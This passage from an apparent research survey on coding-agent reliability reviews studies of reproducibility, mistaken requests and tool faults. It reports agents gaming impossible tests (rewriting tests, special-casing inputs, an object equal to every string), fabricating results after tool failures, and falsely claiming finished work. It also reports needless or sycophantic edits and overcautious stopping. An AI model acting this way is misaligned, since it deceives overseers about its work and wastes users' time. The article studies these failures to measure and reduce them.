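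One of the three failures was a paper on translating programs between languages, which reported that on average 79.9% of translations from Python were correct. In 15 repetitions, the researchers got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%, so variation between runs can't explain the gap. The cause may be the version of GPT-4, which the original paper didn't state, or the software environment, which the researchers had to rebuild.

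Even the conclusion of one paper on summarising code changed when researchers repeated its experiments. The paper had proposed adding certain information to the prompt, but in the repetitions this made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse. The researchers suspect that they had a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may need different prompts.

A match can also be weak evidence that a result is reproducible when repeated runs vary widely. In a paper on finding security flaws, two thirds of the results fell within the expected range. But one measure varied between 50% and 82% over the 30 repetitions, so a wide range of original values would have counted as reproduced.

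*Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2024) warned that an improvement over an earlier paper might come from a change in the model instead of the new method. It recommended publishing the model version, the exact prompts and the date of each query. OpenAI promises that a dated version of a model stays the same, but Angermeir and colleagues couldn't check this because too few papers had specified one. None of the five papers tested a coding agent.

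### Replaying a run and generating it again

A team repeating a run can have the model generate new text or reuse the recorded text, and can rerun the tools or reuse their recorded results. Each combination tests something different.

| Procedure | Model's text | Tool results | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | New | New | The agent can still get this result |
| Controlled replay | New | From a frozen environment | The agent can get this result when only the model's text varies |
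| Re-execution | Recorded | New | The environment still responds in the same way |
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | The scaffold still handles the same material in the same way |

A live rerun is a fresh random draw even if the workspace, model and scaffold are the same, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out. A single match or mismatch is therefore weak evidence.

A list of stored tool results is not enough for controlled replay. If the recorded Django run searched all of `django/core/` and the new run searches only `paginator.py`, the list has no result for the new command. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends a frozen environment or a fixed rule for such cases.

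*Good to Go* (2026) traces full replay to older debugging tools, including the debugger rr and programs that record web traffic. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) stores the request, settings and response for every model call, and the arguments and result for every tool call. It also saves the files' state before and after each call. During a replay, it returns the stored responses and results without contacting the model provider or running the tools.

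*Chronicle* (2026) reports 20 full replays of each of six recorded failures, all identical to the original, as one would expect when replays reuse the model's recorded text. Replay gives developers a reliable way to examine a failure, but no estimate of how often the agent would fail again. The system can also run new code at selected steps and take the rest from the record, so a developer who adds a check before a dangerous command can see whether it would have stopped the recorded failure.

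For re-execution, there is a strict standard. A trajectory is execution-reproducible if it meets two criteria:

1. **Edits:** replaying all the agent's file edits from a known commit (a saved state of the repository) produces exactly the files that the user committed after the run.
2. **Commands:** running all the shell commands again in the same directory gives the recorded output, down to the last byte.

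If the edits replay correctly, they account for the whole patch, which helps an auditor check whether a person changed the code afterwards. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone did, because an agent can also change files with a shell command.

A mismatch in the commands' output suggests that the run depended on something outside the trajectory, such as a package, a web page or the clock. Some mismatches are harmless. For example, the Python testing tool pytest prints how long the tests took, so the output of two successful test runs can differ in a single digit.

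Neither criterion involves querying the model again. The failed Django run could meet both as easily as the successful one, so meeting them shows that the record is sound but not that the agent is reliable.

Suppose an agent's resolve rate falls from 60% in March to 50% in September, which is more than chance would explain. The team can re-execute the March trajectories. If tests that passed in March now fail, the environment has changed. If all the output is the same, the model or scaffold is the more likely cause.

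A result can be repeated on another machine or at a later date only if the original team kept records of the run. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends saving every prompt, response, tool call and tool result, because researchers often can't reproduce an agent's decisions later.

### Projects that do not run for the next person

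The programs that agents write can have the same problem. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, Codex, and a Gemini agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt asked for a complete project that would be "100% reproducible" in a clean environment, with a list of all its dependencies (the packages it needs) and their versions.

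The researchers tested the 300 projects on cloud servers that they reset to the same basic state before each test. They installed only the packages on the agent's list, then ran the project. A project counted as a success only if it ran without repair.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 of 40 | 21 of 35 | 20 of 25 | 73% |
| Gemini | 40 of 40 | 25 of 35 | 7 of 25 | 72% |
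| Codex | 35 of 40 | 19 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 60% |
| All | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

The researchers attribute the low rate for Java to the complicated configuration files of Maven, its build tool. Each agent attempted each prompt only once, so the one-point gap between Claude Code and Gemini could easily be chance, but their gap in Java is too large for that. All three agents date from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

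Of the 95 projects that did not count as successes, 14 did start but needed an outside service such as a database. The researchers sorted the causes as follows:

| Cause | Projects |
|---|---|
| Errors in the code, such as wrong file paths | 50 |
| Output too malformed to run | 16 |
| Other causes, including packages that need conflicting versions | 15 |
| Missing packages | 10 |
| Conflicts with the system | 4 |

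Most of the 66 projects in the first two rows would probably have failed on any machine. The missing packages are the clearest example of code that can work for one person and fail for the next. Suppose a Python project uses the password library bcrypt but doesn't list it as a dependency. The project runs on a computer where another program has already installed bcrypt, but stops with an error on a colleague's computer that doesn't have it.

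Vangala and colleagues distinguish three layers of dependencies. Claimed dependencies are those on the agent's list. Working dependencies also include any the researchers had to add. Runtime dependencies are all the packages the program loads, including those that other packages need. For one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages and left out a fourth that the project needed, and the program loaded 52 when it ran.

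The reported average is 13.5 runtime packages for each claimed one, but the figures conflict. The Java figure appears as both 9.5 and 18.4, and the Python figure as both 2.5 and 12.3. The number of projects with packages missing from their lists is also uncertain. It is 13% of all projects in the text but 13 projects (4.3%) in the detailed table.

A package missing from the agent's list can immediately stop a project from running. The packages that other packages need cause less trouble at first, because the installer fetches them automatically. But in the machine-learning example, the agent's list could fix the versions of only three of the 52 packages. Someone who installs the project a year later may get newer versions of the other 49, and one incompatible release is enough to break it. A project that passed the test could therefore fail later, though the study didn't follow the projects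 over time.

The researchers recommend publishing a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package. They also suggest that agents test their projects in a clean environment before delivering them. This test would catch a missing bcrypt package, but only the lock file protects against changes in later releases. The lock file works only while the old versions can still be downloaded.

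## Requests that are mistaken, contradictory or incomplete

In most of the experiments so far, the agents received requests they could carry out. Real users also report bugs that no longer exist or ask for things that contradict each other, and the agent then has to question the request.

| Fault in the request | Example | What a competent engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is already fixed or never existed | A user reports a crash that a colleague fixed last week | Tries to reproduce it, changes nothing and says so |
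| It assumes something false about the code | "Clear the search cache after each update", in a project with no search cache | Says there is no cache and asks what problem the user noticed |
| Its requirements contradict each other or the tests | The user wants four-digit years, so year 1 is "0001", but a test expects "001" | Points out the conflict and asks which to follow |
| It leaves out necessary information | "Use a fallback value if parsing fails", without the value | Looks for it in the project and asks if it isn't there |

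Reasonable engineers differ on the details. When a bug is already fixed, some maintainers would welcome a test that guards against its return, while others want no change. When a test contradicts a request, the test may be out of date or may record a decision the user has forgotten. When information is missing, some engineers would choose a sensible default and mention it in their report, which saves time if the choice is easy to reverse.

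### Bugs that are already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the developers' fix before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the code unchanged, apart from any added tests, comments or documentation, which the scoring ignored.

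In the easier version of the test, the agent had a working installation and the project's Git history, with the fix as the latest commit. In the harder version, the agent had no Git history and had to install the packages itself.

The agents tested were Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code, and GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source scaffold. Even in the easier version, the agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of tasks. Newer models have replaced most of these models, so the rates may be out of date.

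The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each agent made a needless edit in the easier version.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it, or report that it is absent and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

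Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instructions also allowed them to stop. For Sonnet 4.6, this permission seems to have changed what it did after finding that the bug was already fixed, rather than how often it found this. It did so in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix the bug, and in 81.0% when it could also stop, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instructions treated this as a success. These percentages are approximate because the language model that classified the trajectories missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers had marked.

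Other changes had smaller effects:

- **Evidence:** In the harder version, needless edits rose to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Permission to stop brought them down to 27.1% and 15.0%.
- **A ready-made test:** When the repository already contained a passing test for the reported bug, needless edits fell to 27.3% and 30.0%.
- **More thinking:** Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 38.5% to 34.2%. The main experiment also used the highest effort and gave 39.5%, so the fall may be chance.

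In 87.1% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with needless edits, the agent fixed something other than the reported bug, often a similar problem nearby. The scoring is strict, since a maintainer might want some of those changes, though probably not without being asked.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind, with 10 tasks and 50 runs for each of four older models. All four changed the files in 60% to 90% of runs. The higher rates may partly reflect the scoring, because Mehta counted any non-empty patch as a needless action. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone, and those runs would have failed under Mehta's rule.

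### Fixes that are only partly right

An agent that always did nothing would get a perfect score on the tasks above. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore added 150 tasks in which a weak model, GPT-5 nano, had already written an incorrect fix, so the agent should change the code. Without extra instructions, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the agents were given permission to stop, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

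Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about as often when the existing fix was wrong (70.7%) as when it was right (65.0%), and GPT-5.4 mini did so more often when the fix was wrong. The comparison is inexact because the tasks with wrong fixes were harder; even without the faulty patch, the two models solved only 27.3% and 24.4% of them. Still, the results suggest that the agents could barely tell a correct fix from an incorrect one, and that permission to stop made them less willing to edit but no better at judging fixes.

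The agents did much better at recognising bugs that nobody had tried to fix. Permission to stop didn't reduce the resolve rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.5% with permission and 72.0% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% with permission and 60.8% without it.

### Mistaken complaints about working code

A user can also introduce a false premise during the work by telling the agent that correct code is wrong. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, simulated coding sessions with several turns in which users complained about correct code without naming a case where it failed. Four Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash to 4.0 Argon, edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints. Most of the edits did no measurable damage, though someone still has to review them. Gemini 4.0 Argon broke a working requirement in 7.9%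 of cases and 3.8 Flash in 5.0%.

Telling the agent to resist mistaken requests also leads it to reject some valid ones. Under such rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work.

Bui's alternative is to have the agent privately list its claims about its work before it reads the user's next message. For each claim, the agent notes the evidence, such as a passing test, and its confidence from 0 to 1. If the user then complains vaguely about something the agent is confident of, the agent keeps the code and asks which case failed. If the user describes a specific failure, the agent checks it.

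With this list, needless edits fell to between 23% and 50%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 14 of 20 tasks instead of 11. A larger experiment with 110 tasks used hidden tests to determine whether each complaint was valid. With the list, agents broke a smaller share of working requirements on all four models tested and completed a larger share of tasks on three of them.

The list helps more if the agent writes it before seeing the user's feedback. In Bui's test on finished reports and calculations, 58% were acceptable after the feedback when the agent had no list, 65% when it wrote the list after reading the feedback, and 89% when it wrote the list beforehand. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, with simulated users whose complaints were simpler than many real ones.

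### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, so that no correct program could pass them. One version of each task changed a single expected value, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade edits and told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The study therefore counted every pass as cheating.

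GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test input, or that counted calls to return different outputs for the same input. One test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that compared equal to every string.

Different instructions and permissions changed these rates considerably. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, strict wording alone left it at 54%, but a command that let the agent end the run and call for a human reduced it to 9%. The same command reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents then did worse on ordinary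 tasks. All of these rates come from models that newer ones have since superseded.

Cheating remains a problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse than GPT-5, because such rates depend heavily on the instructions and scaffold.

SpecGuard looks for conflicts before the coding agent starts work. It uses three other agents, all running on the same model. One reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes the required behaviour in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two versions. Lean can then prove that the required behaviour fails a test. In the Django example of four-digit years, the specification gives "0001" for year 1, but the altered test requires "001". The proof is reliable only if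 the translations are accurate. One of the researchers checked 60 successful proofs by hand and found that 52 were faithful to the original task.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found 57.0% of the conflicts in 349 altered tasks. An ordinary language-model judge found 60.2% and raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3% against 6.0%). The judge could have left cases undecided but never did, so it wrongly cleared the other 39.8% of the altered tasks. SpecGuard left 34.9% undecided and wrongly cleared 8.1%. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, wrongly cleared one and left twelve undecided. A team that stopped whenever SpecGuard reported a conflict or left a case undecided would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but also hold up about 24% of the unaltered ones.

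Biyani and Dvijotham also found that 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the issue never mentions. In one task, the issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered value was in a matrix multiplication. An agent that satisfies such a test may write mathematically wrong code, but it doesn't contradict the user's words. Some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* may be of this kind.

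### Missing information

An early test of incomplete requests, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), replaced the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with summaries. In one condition, a simulated user had the full text of each issue and could answer questions, but the models didn't ask any unless the prompt told them to. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) lists several later benchmarks of this kind and notes that most involve single functions or small patches. When an agent builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect its entire structure.

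*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half of them software tasks and half database queries. The researchers made three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Most gaps become apparent only as the agent works, and it can ask a simulated person about them. The table gives results for the software tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

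| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The scores are very low partly because the design requires an agent to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time, and even with an 80% chance per gap, it would do so only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better measure of how well these models ask about gaps, though it is also low.

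The researchers also penalise unnecessary questions. Their Ask-F1 score combines recall $R$, the share of gaps resolved, with precision $P$, the share of questions that were relevant:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%.

*HiL-Bench* deliberately uses facts that only a person can supply, but in real projects an agent can often find the missing facts itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

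In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the shop has usually charged the customer by the time the request times out, so a simple retry would charge them twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't help much, and the agent has to read the logs.

One benchmark has 64 tasks with incomplete instructions, 40 of them in software. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the incomplete instructions than with the full ones. Their scores were 16 to 34 points higher when the prompt told them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs than when it told them to follow the request literally, but still well below their results with full information. The agents' most common failure was in using the available evidence. For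 example, some never opened the relevant record.

### Whether benchmarks favour acting

A common explanation for these results is that benchmarks and training have taught models to act. On SWE-bench, an agent that stops to ask a question scores 0, the same as one that submits a wrong patch, so guessing is the better strategy if a guess has any chance of passing. If a wrong patch instead scored −0.25, a guess with success probability $g$ would be worth $g - 0.25(1-g)$ points on average. This is below zero when $g$ is under 20%, in which case the agent would do better to stop.

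Trinh and colleagues similarly note that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asks about it. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, has the same effect because its tasks nearly always require a change.

In Mehta's results, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs on ordinary tasks but solved only 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, every patch failed. Outside coding, agents also attempt tasks they cannot complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the best of nine models wrongly carried on with 23.5% of tasks after the researchers removed an essential tool.

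None of this proves that training caused the behaviour. Proving it would require training the same model with and without tasks in which doing nothing is correct. Trinh and colleagues did something similar when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't trained on. Training can therefore improve this kind of judgement, whatever caused the problem.

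### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that stops too readily also wastes people's time. In a made-up example, a team gives an agent 1,000 requests, of which 100 are faulty because they concern bugs that are already fixed. An eager agent acts on all 900 valid requests and on 50 of the faulty ones. A cautious agent acts on only 10 of the faulty requests, but it also stops or asks needlessly on 90 of the valid ones.

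| | 900 valid requests | 100 faulty requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | Eager 900, cautious 810 | Eager 50, cautious 10 |
| **Agent stops or asks** | Eager 0, cautious 90 | Eager 50, cautious 90 |

The eager agent makes 50 mistakes, all of them needless edits. The cautious agent makes 100, of which 90 are needless stops. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the eager agent is better overall, although it handles faulty requests much worse. It would also score higher on a benchmark that contained only the valid requests.

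If a needless edit takes an hour to review and undo and a needless question takes ten minutes to answer, the eager agent wastes 50 hours and the cautious one 25. If the agents run overnight and each needless question wastes two hours of work, the cautious agent wastes 190 hours, while the eager one still wastes 50. With these error rates, the cautious agent is the better choice only if a needless edit wastes more than 2.25 times as much time as a needless question.

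The share of faulty requests matters as well. If that share is $q$, an agent acts on a fraction $e$ of faulty requests and stops on a fraction $s$ of valid ones, and the two mistakes cost $c_e$ and $c_s$, the average cost per request is

$$L = q\,e\,c_e + (1-q)\,s\,c_s$$

Bui uses a formula of this form with $q$ fixed at one half, which suits a test with equal numbers of mistaken and valid complaints. In the example above, if both kinds of error count equally, the cautious agent is better only when more than 20% of requests are faulty, but fixing $q$ at one half would make it look better whatever the actual share.

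In FixedBench, an instruction permitting agents to stop reduced needless edits by 15.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 points for GPT-5.4 mini, without lowering their success on ordinary bugs. On partly fixed bugs, both agents stopped more often but solved only 2 to 3 points fewer tasks, because most of their edits there had failed even without the instruction. For these two models, the instruction seems worth using unless a project has many partly fixed bugs.

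Such requests will be more common in some projects than in others. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a finding that duplicates can account for up to 49% of bug reports, but many duplicates describe bugs that are still open. A team can make a rough estimate for its own project by counting the reports it closed without changing any code.

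## Failing tools and workspaces in an unexpected state

An agent given a clear and correct request can still go wrong if a tool fails or the repository is in an unexpected state. Experimenters deliberately cause these problems and record what the agent does next.

### How fault injection works

In fault injection, a program sits between the scaffold and a tool. It lets most calls through but replaces the result of a chosen call with a timeout, an error message, part of the real output or a plausible but wrong value. The rest of the set-up stays the same, so the tester can compare the run with one in which the tool worked.

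Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a second argument, the currency, to a Python function named `convert` and update every call. The repository has 12 calls. The agent searches for `convert(`, and the tester makes the search time out.

The agent can repeat the search. If the fault was temporary, it gets all 12 calls and continues. If the search tool fails every time, the agent can try another route, such as opening the files one by one. If no other route works, it should stop and report that it couldn't find the calls. The worst outcome is that the agent edits only the few calls it has already seen and reports that it has updated them all.

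The tester could instead cut the search results off after seven calls, without an error message. The agent may notice that something is missing and search again, or it may update the seven calls and report success. In the second case, nobody notices the problem until one of the other five calls crashes. A plausible wrong value has a similar effect. For example, a list from an old copy of the repository would look complete but lack the newest calls.

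The tester also has to decide how long the fault lasts, since a retry that makes sense for a temporary fault is useless for a permanent one.

### Invented answers after a tool failure

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents in an environment called RetryRealistic. Its eight tools include tools for reading files, running shell commands, querying a database and calling a web service. The 30 tasks are not coding tasks, but coding agents use many of the same tools.

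The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. The other six were permanent: denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, a failed command, malformed output and partial output. Every task had another route to the answer. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with faults, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one. A run counted as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

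| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabricated answers, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. The percentages of correct answers understate how well agents recover, because they include failures on tasks that an agent could not have solved even with working tools.

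Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned partial output, in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported a total of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The rate for output that was actually incomplete is probably higher, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

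To test whether the reply's content causes this difference, the researchers replaced the result of the same call with a misleading partial result, an empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after the partial result, 19.8% after the empty one and 16.0% after the message. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4, whose fabrication rate was 25% after the partial result and zero after the message, but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

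Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour silent ingestion, in which the agent initially accepts faulty data as valid and builds an answer on it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Reasoning seems to help agents notice the problem. When the researchers had agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

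Their evidence on retries is weaker. With permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But the 20.7% includes the runs with partial data, where no call visibly failed. In runs where access was denied, agents fabricated answers 11% to 15% of the time, however often they retried.

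### Larger models and different scaffolds

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified the problems reported in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, then injected faults in the same proportions. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error, and 10% were delays or missing replies.

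Of these faults, 91% were permanent. That share is probably higher than agents see in practice, because people are less likely to report a fault that goes away by itself. The researchers therefore describe the mix as a stress test.

They ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on three scaffolds. The 25 tasks, such as converting units or looking up national parks, are not coding tasks. The faults reduced the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

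According to the paper's subtitle, "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". To test this, the researchers compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept under faults. The estimated difference between the models was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. That interval is wide given that the agents kept only about 0.4 of their score on average, so the larger model could be much more or much less tolerant than the smaller one. The experiment therefore found no evidence that size helps, but it was too imprecise to show that it doesn't. In RetryRealistic, the larger Llama model gave more correct answers and fewer fabricated ones than the smaller one, but it may just be better at the tasks.

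Some answers also scored well even though the agent never checked them with a tool. In one run, an agent did a series of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Such runs made up 6% of runs with faults and were nearly as common among runs without faults.

The scaffold may matter too. Under faults, agents on LangChain completed 95% to 97% of runs, and those on the OpenAI Agents SDK completed 88% to 95%. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared two agent designs on 20 non-coding tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures. With faults in 15% to 20% of tool calls, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that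 the extra reflection helped. Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

### Why some tests find almost no problem

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum for fault robustness, which seems to contradict these results. One likely reason is that many faults in such tests are temporary. If each call has an independent 20% chance of failing, allowing one retry reduces the chance that every attempt fails to 4%, and allowing two reduces it to 0.8%. An agent that simply repeats failed calls will therefore do almost as well as it would without faults.

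Another likely reason is that agents handle visible errors much better than silent ones. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. Only one of its five subject areas covers code and technical topics, so most of the scenarios are not coding tasks. Four agents passed 39 or 40 of the 40 scenarios with timeouts, error messages, denied permission or changed data formats. On the 40 scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, the best of these four passed 29 and the other three 15 to 19. The weakest agent, based on Llama, passed 26 scenarios in the first group and 13 in the second.

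In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, while the other two noticed the date and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

AgentCheck and RetryRealistic also have different standards for passing. In AgentCheck, an agent passes a timeout scenario if it admits the problem and doesn't invent a value. RetryRealistic would count that run as an honest failure, because the agent could have found the answer by another route.

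These differences probably explain most, but not all, of the conflict. Timeouts cleared half the time at each retry, yet RetryRealistic's agents gave the correct answer in only 60.0% of runs with timeouts. Two of its four models are old Llama models that did poorly throughout, and some tasks may have been too hard for them even without faults. Recent models seem to handle visible, temporary faults well, but the evidence comes mainly from tasks other than coding and doesn't cover incorrect results that look correct.

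### How the agent learns about an error

An error message normally reaches the model as tool output in the middle of a long history. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether the same error has a different effect when it appears elsewhere. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the value and call again if the error names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

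In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases when the error was left in the tool's output. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call from the history and described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always repeated or corrected the call as they should.

Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permission errors when it saw the original output, but after only 2% when the researchers deleted the call. When they kept the call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

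The researchers built this last arrangement into an inference engine, which detects errors and adds the note automatically. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a general test of tool use, the engine raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. On another test, Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference. The engine infers the kind of error from the error's wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors. A version that was always given the correct kind of error scored a further 17 to 19 points higher.

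Woo and colleagues also ran a small test on coding tasks, using Qwen Code with two Qwen3 models. In each of six repositories, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. When the service refused access, the agent still wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, so its contents must have been invented. With the notes switched on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. For temporary failures, the notes raised the larger model's passes from three of six to all six, but the smaller model's fell from three to two. Twelve runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a coding agent can fabricate results after a tool failure, as the agents in RetryRealistic did.

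Faults can also affect the connection between the scaffold and the model. A system called AgentChaos injects faults there, and its developers report drops in pass@1 of up to 50 points, according to Woo and colleagues, who don't mention whether the tasks involve coding.

### Actions that happen twice

Repeating a call that only reads data is harmless, but repeating one that changes something may make the change twice. Suppose a coding agent creates an issue on GitHub and the reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, it may create a duplicate, but if it assumes the first attempt worked, the issue may not exist.

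Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using alerts and support tickets rather than coding tasks. The experiment recorded 96 responses from two models and replayed the actions the models proposed, so it tested the software that carries out actions, not the models' judgement.

In 100 trials, the reply was lost or delayed after the action had taken effect. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of these trials, duplicating every new alert and every ticket update. They never duplicated a change to a case's status, because the receiving system accepted that change only from a particular earlier status and so rejected the second attempt.

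An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Pushing a commit to a repository is idempotent, but posting a comment is not. Software can make an action like posting idempotent by attaching an identifier to it, so that the receiving system ignores any repeat with the same identifier. Xu's full version, which works this way, produced no duplicates in the 100 trials.

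The identifier prevents duplicates, but the agent can't tell from it whether the action happened. Xu kept the identifiers and turned off the step that checks the receiving system afterwards. There were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials on Linux. With the check on, the software resolved every trial.

These safeguards made the software much slower. The full version completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one (3.0 against 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 against 318.8 on Linux). It also marked an action as complete only once a record of it was saved, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved. The trials reuse only 24 cases, so they show what each safeguard does but not how often duplicates occur in practice.

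### Work that an earlier agent left unfinished

A coding agent may also start in a repository that already contains a failed attempt at its task. For example, a user may open a new session after an earlier agent wrongly reported that the work was done. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with 165 starting states from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

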